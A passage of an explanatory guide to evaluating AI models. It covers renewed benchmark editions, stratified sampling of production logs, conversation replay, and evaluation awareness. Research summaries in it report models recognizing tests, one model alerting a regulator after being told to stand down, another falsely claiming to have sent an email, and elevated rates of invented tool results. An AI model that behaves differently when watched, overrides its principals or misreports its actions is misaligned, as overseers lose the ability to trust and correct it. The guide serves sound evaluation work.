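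If a developer has withdrawn an old system, nobody can run it on a new edition. The editions can still be compared if they share some items, called anchors. Suppose an old system scored 70% on the spring edition and 60% on its anchors, and a new system scores 68% on the summer edition and 66% on the same anchors. The anchors suggest that the new system is 6 points better and would have scored about 76% on the spring edition. The summer edition therefore seems to be 8 points harder.

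Anchors fail when they leak, and they are at risk because they stay in use longest. If 5 of the new system's 66 points come from having seen the anchors, it is only 1 point better than the old one, and the summer edition is only 3 points harder. The leak would make the new system look better, and the new edition look harder, than they are. Testers can check for this by holding back a few anchors from each round, as GSM1k did with some of its problems. They should also run the frozen reference on the anchors, because a change in its score would point to a change in the judge, the tools or the model behind an API.

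White and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.997 between successive editions of LiveBench, but a high correlation was almost inevitable because each of the two updates kept about nine tenths of the questions. Among models present in every edition, the average score fell by about 1.2% over both updates. Only about a fifth of the questions were new by then, so the fall on that part of the test must have been several times larger.

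### Objections to renewed tests

Renewal takes money and labor, but automation has reduced both. White and colleagues limit the work by keeping at most 50 models on their list and testing them on about 200 questions a month. Checking items by hand is often the larger expense. A small team could renew its test twice a year and after every policy change, instead of every month.

Another objection is that frequent editions produce noisy rankings. Oh found that comparisons on a test with 57 subjects were least reliable among the top ten models, and that using all 57 subjects instead of 7 didn't make these comparisons more reliable. A new leader each month may therefore mean little. This matters less when testing a fix, because the tester compares two versions of one system on the same items instead of ranking models.

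Automatically produced items also contain more errors than carefully checked ones. Suppose 8% of the items in a new automatic edition are so unclear that every system fails them. A system that scored 80% on a hand-checked edition will then score 73.6%, even if nothing else has changed. A reference system that scored 70% will score 64.4%. Subtracting the reference's 5.6-point drop from the first system's 6.4-point drop reduces the error to 0.8 points. A direct comparison of SWE-bench-Live with SWE-bench Verified doesn't include this correction.

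Scores from different editions may not be comparable. Zhu and colleagues pool results from different versions of LiveCodeBench by assuming that the versions are equally difficult. This allows a longer record, but a tester needs to check that assumption. It is better to name the edition with every score and rerun a few reference systems on each new edition.

### Renewing a test of false promises

The renewed tests described here measure task success. Later editions of adversarial sets such as Dynabench and Petri are designed to be harder to pass or harder to recognize as tests, so a change in score between editions reflects changes in both the system and the difficulty.

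The shop's tester can measure alignment by running the assistant with and without the fix on each edition. The version without the fix then also serves as the frozen reference. Suppose the fix is a prompt line that tells the model to refuse refunds after 30 days, and both versions receive the current policy:

| Edition and prompt | Without the fix | With the fix | Alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|
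| December, "30 days" | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| January, "30 days" | 24% | 22% | 2 points |
| January, "the current window" | 24% | 7% | 17 points |

Retention in January was 2/15, or 13%. The version without the fix did only slightly worse than in December, so harder messages can't explain most of the loss. The prompt line still contained the old refund window, and the assistant promised refunds to customers on days 15 to 30. Replacing the fixed number of days with a reference to the current window seems to restore the gain.

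The developers wrote that new line after seeing the January results, so they need to confirm the 17-point gain on the February edition. That edition should also include customers who bought something in late December and are still entitled to the old 30 days. If the developers had only changed "30 days" to "14 days", the assistant would have made fewer false promises but refused those customers the refunds they were owed.

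## Samples from real use, and tests that look like tests

The shop's tester now knows how the assistant responds to late refund requests, but not how often customers make them. To find out, the tester needs a sample from the logs, the stored conversations with real customers.

### Drawing a sample and reweighting it

The tester first has to define the population. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a policy. Pinterest counts views instead of images because one image may reach a million people and another nobody. The shop has to choose between counting replies and counting conversations. If the assistant repeats a false promise five times to one customer, that is five bad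 replies but one misled customer, so counting conversations makes more sense.

A random sample would contain few late refund requests, so the tester divides the log into groups (strata) and samples each one separately. Suppose 1% of the shop's 100,000 conversations contain a late refund request. The tester takes half of the sample from that 1%.

| | Late refund requests | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
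| Conversations in the log | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Conversations in the sample | 500 | 500 |
| False promises in the sample | 100 | 1 |
| Weight of each sampled conversation | 2 | 198 |
| Estimated false promises in the log | 200 | 198 |

The raw failure rate is 101 in 1,000, or 10.1%. But each sampled late request stands for two conversations in the log, while each of the others stands for 198. The weighted estimate is 398 false promises in 100,000 conversations, or 0.4%, so the raw rate is about 25 times too high.

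The raw rate also exaggerates the benefit of a fix. If the developers cut false promises on late requests from 20% to 5% and nothing else changes, the raw rate falls by 74%, from 10.1% to 2.6%. The weighted rate falls by only 38%, from 0.40% to 0.25%.

Half of the weighted estimate comes from a single false promise among the ordinary conversations. The estimate's standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, the same as for a plain random sample of 1,000. Stratifying doesn't make the overall estimate more precise here, but it gives the tester 500 late requests to study instead of about ten. If nearly all false promises occurred in late requests, it would make the overall estimate more precise too.

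Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of this design. The chance *p* that they select an item is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from a safety model, plus a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. They then divide by that chance:

estimated rate = Σ(views × violation / p) / Σ(views / p)

where violation is 1 or 0. The risk score affects only which items they sample, never how they label them. A bad score therefore makes the estimate noisier, but doesn't bias it. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, found that sampling by a poorly matched score was slightly less efficient than random sampling on a breast-cancer dataset. Adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, although on some other datasets the score worked better alone.

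**Personal data.** Before anyone reads the sample, a program should replace names, addresses and order numbers. It shouldn't just delete the dates, because the right answer depends on how long ago the customer bought the item. Moving all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days preserves that interval, but the tester then has to record which returns policy applied.

**Labels.** Pinterest has a language model label the sample and checks it against the majority vote of human labelers. When violations are rare, the labeler's false alarms distort the estimate more than its misses. If it catches a share *r* of true violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable items, then

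measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.5%, a true rate of 0.4% appears as 0.86%. The tester can solve the equation for the true rate, but the result is sensitive to *f*. Someone who believed *f* was 0.7% would calculate a true rate of about 0.18%. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating both error rates on items drawn with the same sampling design, because a labeler may make more mistakes on risky items.

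### What the logs leave out

Some customers left the shop after a bad answer and never wrote again. Others never asked the assistant for a refund because the website told them to use a form. If the shop removes the form, their requests will move to the chat, and the old weights will be wrong. If the developers let the assistant issue refunds, no old conversation will show how it does this. Complaints are a poor substitute for the missing conversations. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

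Privacy rules and technical limits also restrict which conversations can be sampled. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let their data be used to improve models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their estimates best describe the remaining traffic.

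Even a large sample can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of 1 million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-million behavior may still occur thousands of times a day in a widely used system. It proposes a method that concentrates the sampling budget on the most informative partly written responses. The method helps find rare replies to a known request, but not requests missing from the log.

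### Why an old conversation can't simply be replayed

Once the new assistant would have answered differently from the old one, the rest of a logged conversation no longer shows what the customer would have done. Suppose the old assistant promised the kettle customer a refund, and the customer replied, "Great, where do I send it?" The new assistant would have refused. If the tester sends the customer's reply after that refusal, the customer appears to accept an offer the new assistant never made. If the tester leaves the old promise in the history instead, the test measures how the new assistant handles another system's mistake.

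Williams and colleagues limit this problem by replaying one turn. They cut a conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. The earlier replies still come from the old model. To measure the effect, they gave GPT-5.4 some histories from its own conversations and others from GPT-5.2's. If the histories had been the only source of error, the largest error in any predicted rate would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the two models are closely related, and a team that replaces its whole scaffold could see larger errors.

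Differences between the replay environment and the real product caused the largest errors. Tools are especially hard to replay. The shop's order tool, for example, would return today's record instead of the one from the day of the conversation. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had one language model simulate the tools and another try to tell the simulated continuations from the real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the first model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

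### How well production samples predict behavior

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, then compared them with the rates after release. These are some of the results per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
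| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were good, but the last two predicted a fall where the rate rose. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They were closer than that assumption to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the main preregistered test showed no advantage. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the forecasts were closer in eight of those, but developers can't know in advance which rates will change.

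Replay predicted changes in misbehavior better than tests on prompts selected for difficulty. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with its models, include results on real prompts chosen because they had previously caused misbehavior. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to such prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the selected prompts predicted seven. Using real messages is therefore not enough to estimate how often misbehavior occurs if the tester selects them for difficulty.

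Outside testers rarely have access to a company's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, to predict rates of misaligned behavior. For three GPT-5 models, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. They were much worse for behavior involving tools and longer tasks. WildChat is a poor substitute for agent logs because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

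### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a shift between test and use that the test itself creates. The shop's test messages might all come from "Test Customer", mention order 12345 and contain no typing errors. Suppose a fix cuts false promises from 20% to 5% in such conversations, but only from 20% to 17% in conversations that look real. Retention is then 20%, because only 3 of the 15 percentage points of improvement remain. Adding more test conversations with the same cues would not reveal this.

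Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which records of its own behavior came from tests. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of these judgments.

Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested while working. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on scheming tests, 0.018% of real conversations, and no runs on coding and mathematics tests. These figures exclude any awareness the model did not put into words. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

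### More realistic audits

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* tests two ways to make audits with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, harder to recognize. The first, critique refinement, works on each message or tool result that the auditor produces:

1. The auditor drafts four candidates.
2. A copy of the audited model criticizes each candidate for looking like a test, and the auditor revises it. This happens twice.
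3. The copy compares the candidates in pairs, and the most realistic one continues the audit.

The researchers ran 149 scenarios on four models. To measure realism, they showed the audited model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell audits from real use, it would pick the audit 50% of the time.

| Audited model | Wins, standard Petri | Wins, critique refinement | Judged misbehavior |
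|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Three of the models may have behaved well in the standard audits because they recognized the tests, but the revised audits also changed the requests. The new versions were longer and less blunt, and they put less pressure on the model. In one standard audit, the system prompt openly described a drug marketplace, and Sonnet refused to help. In the realistic version, the prompt resembled ordinary shopping software, and Sonnet returned a ranked list of sellers before it recognized what the task involved. Its behavior may have changed because the test cues were missing or because the harm was less obvious.

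The fall for GPT-5.5 has a similar explanation. Much of its misbehavior in standard audits was drastic action nobody had requested, such as alerting a regulator after a manager had told it to stand down. The realistic audits rarely created the kind of emergency that prompts such action. The longer audits gave Opus more opportunities to make false reports, such as claiming to have sent an email when it had no email tool.

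To isolate evaluation awareness, a tester would have to keep the request fixed and change only the cues. A different model also needs to check the realism scores, because the audited model helped choose the candidates and then judged the finished audits.

The second method, DISH, runs the audited model inside a real coding scaffold, such as Claude Code, while the auditor controls what the model sees. On 24 versions of coding scenarios, DISH raised Sonnet's win rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. The gains for the other three models were too small to distinguish from chance. Combining both methods worked best on these scenarios. When the auditor tried to recreate ordinary coding sessions, the best single method's win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

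In 2026, misconfigured evaluations reached real outside systems, so testers shouldn't try to make tests realistic by giving an agent unrestricted access to live services. The shop can instead use a copy of its order tool that looks the same to the assistant but records attempted refunds without issuing them.

### Finding the cause

A sample of real use can measure frequency and also reveal kinds of input or behavior that nobody thought to test. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found the browser-as-calculator behavior before GPT-5.1's release. That behavior was the only new misbehavior they knew of in the period, so the result is limited evidence that such audits find most new problems.

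Observation alone doesn't show why a rate changed. If false promises fall from 0.40% to 0.25% in the month after a fix, the fix may have worked, or fewer customers may have asked for late refunds. OpenAI reports that improving a long-running model on tests built from real incidents led to safer behavior in production. But it also added monitoring of the model's actions, which could explain some of the improvement.

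To isolate the effect of the fix, the shop can randomly assign each customer to the old or the new assistant. Detecting the difference between 0.40% and 0.25% with 80% power would take about 22,000 conversations per version. If the tester looks only at late refund requests, about 72 per version are enough, drawn from roughly 7,200 conversations.

Pinterest needs fewer labels for such experiments. According to *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), it estimates the violation rate for each range of a content score from one global sample, then uses those rates to calculate results for individual experiments. The shop can't use this method because its fix is meant to change the failure rate for the same kind of request, so the tester has to label replies from both versions.

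During the experiment, some customers also keep receiving the old assistant's false promises. To avoid this, the tester can run both versions on the same sample of customers' first messages without sending the replies. That shows how the fix changes the first reply, but not how customers would respond to it.
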